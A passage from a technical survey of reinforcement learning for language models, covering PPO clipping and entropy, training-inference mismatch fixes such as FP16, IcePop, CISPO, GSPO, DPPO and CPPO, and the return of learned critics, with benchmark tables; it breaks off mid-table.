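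$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,e^{-\delta},\qquad \mathbb{E}[e^{-\delta}]>1$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the two rounding errors. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, but the exponential biases the ratio upward on average. For example, values of +0.03 and −0.03 multiply the ratio by 0.9704 and 1.0305, which average 1.00045. This bias works against Clip-Higher.

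The average bias is small, less than 0.01% for a token with a probability of 0.01. The gaps between the numbers BF16 can store probably matter more. For such a token, the stored log-probabilities are multiples of 1/32, so the observed ratio can be 1.245 or 1.284 but no value in between. DAPO's upper limit is 1.28, so some tokens with a true ratio of 1.26 lose their gradient. Near the lower limit of 0.8, the possible values are 0.804 and 0.779, so some tokens with a true ratio of 0.79 are not clipped.

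Rounding changed the clipping outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, so it may not fully explain why DAPO's entropy rose after the fix. Petrenko and colleagues also switched training to the more precise FP16 format, which reduces the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

The same paper gives a theorem that PPO's clipping limits how much entropy can change in an update:

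$$(1-\epsilon_{\text{low}})\,H_{\text{old}} \le H_{\text{new}} \le (1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,H_{\text{old}}$$

The proof assumes that the ratio of every token in the vocabulary stays inside the band. Clipping doesn't enforce this, because it only removes the gradient of sampled tokens that have already left the band. A single large step from 50/50 to 90/10 would cut entropy by 53%, while the theorem allows a fall of only 20%. The bound also can't explain why DAPO's entropy rises, since a higher ceiling doesn't raise entropy. Xu and colleagues' measurements of individual tokens are better evidence for the cause of that rise.

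### When lower entropy helps

Reducing entropy can improve accuracy even without correct answers to train on. Petrenko and colleagues cite work that only minimised entropy, and other work that rewarded agreement with the model's own majority answer or gave random rewards. They attribute the gains to sharpening, which makes a base model's most likely answer even more likely. This raises average accuracy if that answer is usually right.

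Suppose a model answers problem A correctly 60% of the time and problem B 30% of the time, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer to each problem every time. Making it always give its most frequent answer raises average accuracy from 45% to 50%, but it can no longer solve B. Petrenko and colleagues likewise note that this kind of training can help when the model gets one attempt at a problem and hurt when it gets many.

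Raising entropy can also go with worse results. In their AIME experiments with a 32-billion-weight model and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the methods that raised entropy most scored lowest:

| Method | Change in entropy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +28% | 53% | 39% |
| GRPO | +40% | 51% | 36% |
| REPO-R | +117% | 49% | 35% |
| ADAPO | +198% | 46% | 34% |
| DAPO | +519% | 43% | 31% |

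The comparison of five methods on one model shows that higher entropy doesn't guarantee better exploration. It doesn't show that entropy caused the difference, and the pattern was much weaker with the 8-billion-weight model. DAPO reports an undesirable rise in entropy in its own runs. Because of GRPO's length bias, training barely discouraged long stretches of gibberish, so both entropy and response length grew.

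A model with low entropy doesn't always solve a narrower range of problems. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with one update per batch ended with almost no entropy. Given 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, it still solved more problems than the runs with the entropy bonus, Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov or KL-Cov.

Chen and colleagues use clipping limits that are wider for unlikely tokens than for likely ones, and change them during training to control entropy. One schedule raises entropy in the first half of training with a wider upper limit, then reduces it in the second half by gradually widening the lower limit. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this schedule averaged 56.1% over six benchmarks, compared with 53.6% for Clip-Higher and 51.4% for GRPO. On the general Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 47.4%, slightly below Clip-Higher's 47.8%. A third schedule, which lets entropy swing up and down within a shrinking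 range, averaged about 48.4% on the general model, so the best schedule seems to depend on the starting model.

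## Clipping redesigned for large vocabularies, 2025–2026

DAPO raises the upper limit in PPO's clipping rule but still clips based on the probability ratio of the sampled token. From mid-2025, several groups argued that this ratio is the wrong test for a model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, and proposed replacements. Much of their evidence comes from training runs that collapsed, often because of a numerical problem that the early robot experiments didn't have.

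### How the ratio misjudges a change

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares how PPO treats two tokens. The first rises in probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it even though less than 1% of the probability has moved. The second falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81. That is just inside the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, so PPO does not clip it, although 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens.

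The total variation distance measures how much probability has moved. If $\mu$ is the policy that generated the text and $\pi$ is the policy in training, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu,\pi)=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi(a)-\mu(a)|=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\Big[\Big|\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\Big|\Big]$$

The second form comes from multiplying and dividing each term by $\mu(a)$. It shows that half the ratio's distance from 1 is a one-sample estimate of the total variation distance. PPO's test, $|r-1|\le\epsilon$, therefore relies on a single draw from this average. Adding a third token to the example shows how poor that draw can be:

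| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | One-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.096 |
| Second | 0.0099 | 0.19 | 19.2 | 9.1 |
| Third | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 49.5 |

The average of the estimates, weighted by the old probabilities, is 0.19, the correct distance. But 99% of samples give about half that value, and the rest give 9 or more, although the distance can't exceed 1.

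Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and removed clipping only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster, and removing both limits worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens, an extreme version of DAPO's change, kept entropy high but sped up learning only a little. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy then collapsed and the reward fell. This suggests that the lower limit affects speed more than DAPO's reasoning implied, though the test used one small model.

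### The improvement guarantee for long text

TRPO's guarantee subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is infinite at the discount of 1 that language models use. Qi and colleagues derived a version for responses of at most $T$ tokens:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\;\ge\;L'_\mu(\pi)-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\xi$ is the largest possible absolute reward, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance at any point in any response. The surrogate is $L'_\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\sum_t(r_t-1)]$, where $R$ is the reward and $r_t$ is the ratio of token $t$.

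The square of the length appears because the surrogate treats each token's change separately. The exact correction for a whole response is the product of its $T$ ratios. Expanding that product gives 1, plus a term for each token, a term for each pair of tokens, and so on. The surrogate keeps the single-token terms and omits the rest. There are $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, and each can contribute an error proportional to $D_{\max}^2$.

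TRPO's guarantee was already uninformative for robots, and it is far weaker for long text. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the classical bound for a 4,096-token response with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. The bound permits an error of up to 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. For a 100-token response with the same KL limit, it permits an error of up to 0.99.

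Li and colleagues also proved tighter bounds. One grows with $T^{3/2}$ and gives 35 in the same example. Another grows only in proportion to $T$ and gives 4.1 if the two policies' distributions over whole responses are also close. That is still more than four times the maximum reward, though they call the result non-vacuous. Qi and colleagues also have a linear bound, whose error is $4\xi$ times the expected sum of the token distances. For a 4,096-token response, that error is below the maximum reward only if the average distance per token is under about 0.00006.

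### One model, two sets of probabilities

Most training systems use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients, because each is faster at its task. Yao, Liu and colleagues showed in August 2025 that the two programs can compute very different probabilities for the same token, even with identical parameters. For some tokens, the generating program, vLLM, gave a probability of 1 while the training program, FSDP, gave 0.

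This training–inference mismatch has two main numerical sources:

- **Number formats.** Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. The common BF16 format has only 7 bits for the digits of a number, and the next value it can store above 1 is 1.0078. Small differences accumulate as a response gets longer.
- **Expert routing.** Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model uses. Li and colleagues give an example in which a token has a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other.

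Mismatch means a batch is never strictly on-policy. Even if the software updates the policy once per batch and then discards the data, the gradient is biased because the responses come from $\mu$ but the gradient is computed as if they came from $\pi$. Training on responses from older versions of the policy adds a further gap.

PPO's clipping can make this worse. Suppose a routing difference gives a token a probability of 0.001 during generation and 0.9 during training, a ratio of 900. If the response was wrong, PPO treats the token as a bad action that has become more likely and doesn't clip it, so the update is 900 times its normal size.

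The mismatch can also compound during training. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, proves that under certain conditions the divergence between the two programs grows by at least a fixed factor with every update. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that every algorithm that eventually collapsed first showed a growing mismatch.

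### Correcting the mismatch or removing it

The standard correction is an importance weight, which multiplies each sample's gradient by $\pi/\mu$. For a whole response, this weight is the product of the token ratios and can become extreme. If the log-probabilities differ by 0.001 per token in the same direction, the weight after 10,000 tokens is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Yao and colleagues therefore used a separate weight for each token and capped it:

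$$w_t=\min\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)},\,C\Big)$$

Both probabilities use the parameters that generated the response, so this weight corrects only the mismatch. PPO's ratio corrects for parameter changes since generation. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, from the same team, reports that these truncated importance weights stabilise training even when the generating program uses a heavily compressed model.

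IcePop, the method in *Every Step Evolves*, discards a token if its weight is below 0.5 or above 5, and otherwise uses the weight unchanged. On a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters, it raised AIME 2025 accuracy by more than 14% from 63%, and its final score was about 6% higher in relative terms than that of training with truncated weights. On Ring-1T, training with ordinary GRPO became unstable as the mismatch and the gradients grew, but training with IcePop stayed stable.

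Other groups tried to remove the cause of the mismatch between the probabilities computed by the generating and training programs. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, traced it in one model to the output layer. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the reward did not rise until the team computed that layer in 32-bit precision, which increased the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from roughly 0.9 to 0.99. For expert routing, *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) records which experts the generating program used and makes the training program use the same ones. *PR2* (2026) points out that these recorded routes go out of date when the software updates the policy several times per batch, so it trains a small predictor of later routes.

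The simplest fix is to use FP16, an older 16-bit format with 10 bits of precision instead of BF16's 7. FP16 covers a much smaller range of numbers, so training software has to scale up gradients to keep small ones from rounding to zero, but common libraries already do this. In Qi and colleagues' study, switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

They tested it on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved 20–80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually reach nearly 100% accuracy on these. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software library and 84% in another, then collapsed. Truncating the importance weights raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but only delayed the collapse. Discarding responses with extreme weights kept training stable, but learning was slow and accuracy reached 95%. With FP16, a plain policy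 gradient with uncapped importance weights reached 99%.

FP16 also helped a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Qi and colleagues note that its limited range could cause problems in extremely large models, and that developers may prefer even less precise formats for speed. Those developers would still need an algorithm that handles mismatch.

### CISPO: keep every token but cap its weight

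MiniMax found that clipping limited how much its model learned from rare forking tokens such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck". When one of them appeared in a correct answer, the first update raised its probability so much that PPO clipped it for the rest of the 16 updates on that batch. DAPO's higher limit did not help enough.

In PPO, a token's gradient is $r_t\hat A_t\nabla\log\pi$ until clipping sets it to zero. MiniMax's clipped importance-sampling policy optimization (CISPO) never sets it to zero. It limits only the multiplier:

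$$\hat r_t\,\hat A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t),\qquad \hat r_t=\min(r_t,\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})$$

CISPO treats the capped ratio $\hat r_t$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. If the cap is 2 and the ratio for a token with positive advantage reaches 5, PPO's gradient for that token is zero, while CISPO still raises the token's probability, with a multiplier of 2.

On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues that found CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms. CISPO's weakness is the lack of a trust region. Capping the multiplier slows changes in a token's probability but never stops them.

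### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to token ratios for another reason. Importance weights work by averaging over many samples from the same distribution, but training sees only one token at each point in a response. They argue that the resulting weights mostly add noise, and that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

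$$s(y)=\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{1/|y|}$$

It then applies PPO's clipped objective with $s$ in place of the token ratio, so it keeps or drops all the tokens in a response together. Because $s$ is an average, the clipping band is narrow, from 0.9997 to 1.0004. At the upper limit, a 1,000-token response is about 1.5 times as likely as before, and a 10,000-token response is about 55 times as likely.

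The Alibaba team developed GSPO mainly for mixture-of-experts models. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts used for a given response changed after each update, which made token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO trained properly only when the software reused the old policy's experts. GSPO didn't need this, and it learned faster even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens.

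This success probably comes from GSPO's clipping rather than its importance weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weights and kept the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. Weights inside the clipping band differ from 1 by at most 0.04%, so removing them should have little effect.

Averaging can also hide a large change at one token. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in a 10,000-token response and nothing else changes, $s$ is 0.9998, which is inside the band.

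### DPPO: limit the probability that moves

Qi and colleagues' divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) keeps PPO's structure but replaces its clipping test. DPPO drops a token only if the update would push the token's ratio further from 1 and the distance between the two policies already exceeds a limit $\delta$.

Calculating the full distance at every token takes too much memory, so the simplest version counts only the sampled token:

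$$D_t=|\pi(y_t\mid s_t)-\mu(y_t\mid s_t)|$$

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* writes this method as PPO with a clipping range of $\delta/\mu(y_t\mid s_t)$ instead of $\epsilon$, which limits the change in a token's probability to $\delta$. With $\delta=0.15$, a token with probability 0.99 can fall to 0.84, while PPO with $\epsilon=0.2$ would let it fall to 0.79. A token with probability 0.0001 can rise to about 0.15, instead of 0.00012 under PPO. A second version also compares the 20 most likely tokens and performed about the same.

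The simple version puts no lower limit on any token with a probability below $\delta$, since that probability can't fall by more than $\delta$. Removing only the lower limit caused entropy to collapse in the 1.7-billion-parameter experiment, but removing the upper limit as well prevented the collapse, and DPPO loosens both limits.

On the same 1,460 problems, DPPO stayed stable and reached nearly perfect accuracy, while CISPO, the uncapped policy gradient and MiniRL all collapsed. MiniRL is a PPO variant that measures its ratio from probabilities recomputed by the training program. This arrangement is common, and the documentation for verl, a widely used training library, describes three separate policies: one that generated the data, one that serves as the reference point for clipping, and one in training. When Qi and colleagues changed DPPO to measure from the recomputed probabilities,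 it collapsed too. This is good evidence that the trust region should be centred on the policy that generated the text. Centring it there also avoids the recomputation, which accounts for about 25% of training.

In their most informative experiment, they looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. They started from the uncapped policy gradient and blocked updates only for tokens in below-average responses whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This made training stable, even though it never blocked more than 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to stabilise training. The collapse therefore seems to come from heavily penalising a few tokens that the model considered likely, which PPO's ratio test is slow to prevent.

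DPPO also learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's clipping limits in five larger experiments. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO did better without copying the expert routes than the other methods did with it.

### Trust region masking: drop the whole response

Li and colleagues argue that dropping single tokens can't restore TRPO's guarantee. Setting a token's gradient to zero leaves the two policies just as different as before, and the rest of the response still follows from that token. Their method, trust region masking, rejects the whole response if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a limit:

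$$M(y)=1\ \text{ if }\ \max_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\le\delta,\ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A variant limits the average over the response rather than the maximum. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, PPO's clipping made training less stable than importance weights alone, while both forms of masking kept it stable. Looser limits on the maximum and the average worked only when combined.

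Masking doesn't deliver the guarantee either, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem requires the limit to hold in every context the model could reach, so it doesn't apply if any response needs masking. The limit of 0.05 in their experiments is also 500 times the value in their numerical example. In practice, masking helps by removing the responses with the most erratic gradients.

Discarding a whole response when any token breaks the limit creates a bias against long responses. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the limit, about 90% of 1,000-token responses are kept, but only about 37% of 10,000-token ones. Li and colleagues propose versions of the rule that correct for length.

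### Stricter limits near the start

In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) return to dropping tokens but make the limit depend on position. A change to one token affects every token after it, so changes matter most at the start of a response and hardly at all at the end. In the bound, the error from token $t$ is proportional to $T-t$, the number of tokens that follow it.

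Their method, cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimization (CPPO), gives each position a weight $w_t$ that falls steadily from 1 to 0.8. Like DPPO, it never blocks an update that brings the two policies closer together. It keeps any other update only if

$$w_tD_t\;\le\;\min\big\{\delta,\;\;\delta+\delta_b W_{t-1}-S_{t-1}\big\}$$

where $S_{t-1}$ is the sum of the weighted distances so far and $W_{t-1}$ is the sum of the weights. With $\delta=0.15$, the limit on the distance rises from 0.15 at the first token to 0.19 at the last. The second term is a running budget. If $\delta_b=0.015$ and the first 100 tokens have weights close to 1, the budget after them is 0.15 + 1.5 = 1.65. If they have already used 1.6, the next token may move by only 0.05.

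The theory again explains the design better than it justifies the numbers. For an 8,000-token response at these settings, the error bound falls from about 2.9 million with a uniform limit to 360,000, which is still far above the maximum reward of 1. The experiments are more convincing. Each half of the method beat DPPO alone, and assigning the position weights in random order removed some of the gain, so their order seems to matter.

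### Drop the token, drop the response or cap the weight

Mao and colleagues also ran most of these methods on the same data. The table gives the best average score on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 for four Qwen3 models:

| Method | Response to a large change | 1.7B, post-trained | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B mixture-of-experts base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with DAPO's limits | Drops the token, by ratio | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
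| CISPO | Caps the weight | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | Collapsed |
| DPPO | Drops the token, by distance | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Masking by maximum | Drops the response | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Masking by average | Drops the response | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | Drops the token, by distance and position | **31.9** | **12.8** | **31.1** | **54.8** |

CPPO's lead over DPPO comes from the fairest comparison, because both methods use the same distance measure and the same $\delta$. But the team picked each method's best checkpoint using the same 90 problems on which it reports results, and it adjusted $\delta_b$ to each response when training base models.

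The results for the other methods depend on the model. CISPO beat DPPO on all three smaller models but failed on the mixture-of-experts model, where routing makes the mismatch larger. This may explain why MiniMax could rely on CISPO after fixing its output layer while others saw it collapse. However, CISPO also collapsed on Qi and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, which has no experts. Rejecting responses for a single bad token worked worst on the largest model, perhaps because routing differences often produce such tokens. Rejecting responses by their average across tokens did about as well as DPPO.

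Findings on truncated weights also conflict. Yao and colleagues found that they stabilise training, and in the FP16 study they delayed collapse, but in the DPPO experiments the versions with truncated weights collapsed sooner than those without. Qi and colleagues suggest that truncation mostly affects unlikely tokens, whose ratios vary most, and so reduces the influence of the same tokens that clipping does. The question remains open, and *Regularized Score Centering* (November 2026) still compares its method with uncapped weights, capped weights, PPO-style clipping and whole-response masking.

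### When plain clipping is enough

All these methods deal with data from a policy that differs from the one being trained, and they have little effect when the difference is small. With one update per batch and no mismatch, clipping, capping and masking all leave the gradient unchanged.

The FP16 study supports this. Once both programs used FP16, GRPO with ordinary clipping performed almost the same as GSPO, truncated weights and whole-response masking, even with four updates per batch. GRPO scored slightly lower on AIME 2024 and slightly higher on AIME 2025. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) similarly found that importance weights, clipping and reuse of expert routes all help stability, and that stable runs from the same base model reach similar final performance.

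This evidence is strongest for small models that don't use mixture-of-experts. The FP16 study compared algorithms on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and all its mixture-of-experts runs included some correction for mismatch. Clipping may also slow training that is stable, since removing the limits on unlikely tokens made the 1.7-billion-parameter model learn faster. Plain clipping is probably good enough for a team that can match its training and inference programs closely and generate fresh responses often. The case for DPPO or CPPO is stronger when a team reuses each batch many times, trains on old responses or generates text in a low-precision format.

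## Learned critics return and are compared on robots and language models, 2026

Most of the methods with redesigned clipping still used GRPO's group comparisons to estimate advantages. In 2026, more training moved from single answers to agents, models that run commands or call other tools, read the results and continue for dozens of turns. Sampling a whole group of these long runs for every prompt took a lot of compute.

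A group can't enter training until its slowest rollout finishes. If seven of eight attempts at a programming task take ten minutes and the eighth takes an hour, the seven wait 50 minutes. With a policy update every five minutes, they fall another ten versions out of date. Some settings also allow only one attempt per prompt, so the baseline can't come from a group, and a critic is the obvious candidate to provide it.

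Ordinary critics had seemed to add little, however. In *Hista and Numca*, researchers froze a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained a PPO critic on its solutions, and compared the critic's predictions with the model's success rate over 20 fresh continuations. On unseen data, the critic's average error was 0.161, against 0.164 for the plain group average, and the two sets of predictions were nearly identical. Such a critic adds nothing to GRPO but is still useful with one rollout per prompt, when there is no group to average.

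### GenAC: a critic that reasons before it scores

An ordinary critic reads a partial solution and outputs a number in a single pass. Shan, Zhong and colleagues argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) that a single pass is too little computation. Results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions need more sequential steps than a network of fixed depth can perform, so a larger critic wouldn't help. Shan, Zhong and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a frozen 8-billion-parameter model. The error was about the same at every size and varied sharply between random seeds. This experiment is better evidence than the theory, which concerns specially constructed problems.

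Generative actor-critic (GenAC) splits a response into segments of about 120 tokens. The critic writes out its reasoning for each segment, then rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a stronger model is more likely to succeed from the same half-finished solution. Even with this information, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129 when used as a critic without training for the task, compared with 0.051 for GenAC's trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

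The critic also learns by reinforcement learning. If it predicts $\hat v$ and the final reward is $r$, its own reward is $1-(r-\hat v)^2$. On average, this is highest when the critic predicts the policy's true success probability. For example, when the policy succeeds 30% of the time, predicting 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.79, while predicting 0 gives 0.70.

GenAC's critic picked the best of eight possible next segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% by chance. The policy improved less, with GenAC averaging 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for VC-PPO, the 2025 method with a pretrained critic. Two more VC-PPO runs reached 50.9% and 51.2%, and Shan and colleagues report only one GenAC run. Each GenAC iteration takes about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. GenAC samples eight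 responses per prompt, so slow rollouts still delay training.

### SAO: one rollout per prompt

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) dropped the group. In their method, SAO, each rollout enters training as soon as it finishes, and a critic supplies the baseline. Like IcePop, SAO ignores tokens whose probability ratio falls outside a fixed band.

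Most of the other changes are meant to keep the critic accurate. It trains on many rollouts before reinforcement learning begins, and is then updated twice for every policy update to keep up as the policy changes. Hou and colleagues also freeze its attention layers, which they found were the main source of unstable gradients.

An agent's rollout mixes tokens that the model wrote with tokens that came back from a tool. Ordinary GAE would step from the model's last token to the first token of the tool's output, where the critic has to value text the policy didn't choose. SAO skips the output. If $V_{\text{last}}$ is the prediction at the last token of one action and $V_{\text{next}}$ the prediction at the first token of the next action, the residual is

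$$\delta = r + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{last}}$$

Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per batch | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| Critic's attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| GRPO with SAO's token masking | 93.5% | 70.8% |
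| No critic; average of the prompt's last eight rewards | 79.8% | 55.3% |

On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, SAO solved 29.8% and GRPO with the same masking solved 27.0%. The two were close for the first 400 steps and then separated. Some of the gap may come from how the prompts were sampled rather than from the critic. Both methods used 128 rollouts per batch, but SAO's came from 128 prompts and GRPO's from 16. The last row is stronger evidence for the critic, since that version also used one rollout per prompt.

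### Best Practice Critic Optimization, step by step

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (BPCO), from August 2026, started with the default PPO settings in the verl library and changed one thing at a time. It used the 1,460 solvable problems from the FP16 study.

At $\lambda = 1$, replacing PPO's ratio clipping with DPPO stopped the reward from collapsing. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made training unstable again because the critic's errors entered the advantages. The researchers kept 0.99 for the next steps as a stress test.

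**Values bounded to the reward range.** A standard critic ends in a linear layer that can output any number. This suits a simulated cheetah, whose return has no obvious limit, but a chance of success can't be 1.4 or −0.3. BPCO passes the layer's output $z$ through an arctangent:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan z\Big)$$

With rewards of 0 or 1, an output of 0 gives a value of 0.5, an output of 1 gives 0.75, and an output of 10 gives 0.97. The extreme predictions disappeared, and the training reward approached 1 even with $\lambda = 0.99$.

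**Final-reward targets.** With the usual GAE targets, the critic appeared to explain nearly all the variation, but only because those targets were largely made up of its own predictions. Training the critic on the final reward, as VC-PPO does, made the policy learn faster and more steadily.

**No batch normalisation of advantages.** Many PPO programs subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by its standard deviation. When a policy has almost mastered its problems, the true advantages are tiny. Dividing advantages of around ±0.01 by a standard deviation of 0.01 turns them into ±1, so noise drives updates as large as those at the start of training. Subtracting the average can also reverse an advantage's sign. In a batch that averages +0.1, a token with an advantage of +0.05 is shifted to −0.05 and becomes less likely. Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same and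 accuracy on AIME 2025 held up better. In the large robot study of 2020, normalising advantages had also made little difference.

The policy learned faster when the critic's input included the correct answer, but its AIME accuracy peaked earlier and then declined, which suggests the policy overfit the small set of training problems.

**Length-adaptive GAE.** The last step, tested without the reference answer, replaced the fixed $\lambda$ with VAPO's length-adaptive rule. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest but later lowered AIME accuracy. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 avoided that decline but slowed learning. The length-adaptive rule was the best compromise.

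The researchers compared BPCO with a critic baseline that already had final-reward targets and length-adaptive GAE, so that only the bounded values and raw advantages differed. They also tested Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. All three methods used DPPO and the same number of rollouts. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, BPCO did best on a set of 40,300 problems. On a post-trained 30-billion-parameter model, the critic baseline stopped improving after 100 steps, and BPCO beat both alternatives. On the base version of that model, BPCO only matched Dr. GRPO. Restoring advantage normalisation did little harm on the larger problem set, probably because training ended before the advantages had become small. The evidence for bounded values is therefore stronger than the evidence against normalisation. As with SAO, BPCO saw many more different prompts than Dr. GRPO, and the comparison does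 not count the computation used to train the critic.

### Critics with hidden information

The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the finished policy will never have. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), the policy received only camera images while the critic received the simulator's full state, which improved performance significantly. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) later objected that those images showed almost the whole workspace, so the critic had little hidden information to use. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* also cites two programs that learned StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players can't see most of the map, with critics that had access to the hidden parts of the game.

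Giving the critic a reference answer doesn't change the correct value, because the prompt already determines that answer, but it makes the value much easier to estimate. If the problem is 17 times 24, a critic that has the answer 408 can recognize that a partial solution leading to 398 is wrong without doing the multiplication itself.

Hidden information given to a critic must meet the usual condition for a baseline, which is that it doesn't depend on the response being scored. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that a reference answer meets this condition, as does the text of other responses to the same prompt. If the critic received the current response's own reward, it would predict that reward perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

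In each of four experiments with 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the critic with hidden information led to the highest training reward. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic received the completed grid. An ordinary critic did worse there than a group average, perhaps because it had to solve much of the puzzle to judge a move. With BPCO, giving the critic the reference answer helped on the set of 40,300 problems, but giving it the grading rubric for open-ended questions improved its predictions without improving the policy.

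### Training while the critic is still inaccurate

A new critic gives poor advantages exactly when the policy has most to learn. Venkatraman and colleagues' second method, TETHER, mixes the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other responses in the group:

$$b = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}} + \rho V$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at zero, and after each batch the software moves it towards the value that would have best predicted the rewards. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but trailed the group average on Sudoku. *Li2SAO* (2026) instead switches once, from group comparisons to single rollouts, when the critic is accurate enough. Without the large pretraining stage, SAO starts slowly, which the paper attributes to the untrained critic. It also found that the critic helped with long sequences of tool calls but added little on single-turn reasoning.

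In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) improved the pretraining. The starting policy rarely writes long, correct solutions, so they added solutions from policies of different strengths. They also found that the critic's new output layer produces much larger gradients than the rest of the network. If the output layer's gradient has length 50 and the rest has length 0.5, the usual cap of 1 on the total length shrinks the rest to 0.01. They raised the cap to 10, which would leave the rest at 0.1.

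*FOCUS* (2026) runs extra rollouts where they should reduce the critic's error most. It beat GRPO and VinePPO on legal reasoning, web search and finding relevant code, with the same amount of generation per step.

### When is a critic worth having?

An earlier comparison on classical control tasks had favoured critics. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO, which uses a learned critic, clearly beat every critic-free method, including GRPO, on four of five tasks, among them HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The exception was CartPole, which has short episodes. But PPO updated after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while the critic-free methods waited for complete episodes. On HalfCheetah, PPO therefore got nearly eight times as many rounds of updates from the same million steps.

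Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, varied the batch size instead of fixing it. They trained over 1,200 policies, 96 of them language models:

| | Pendulum and HalfCheetah | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Two-layer network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Longest rollout | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
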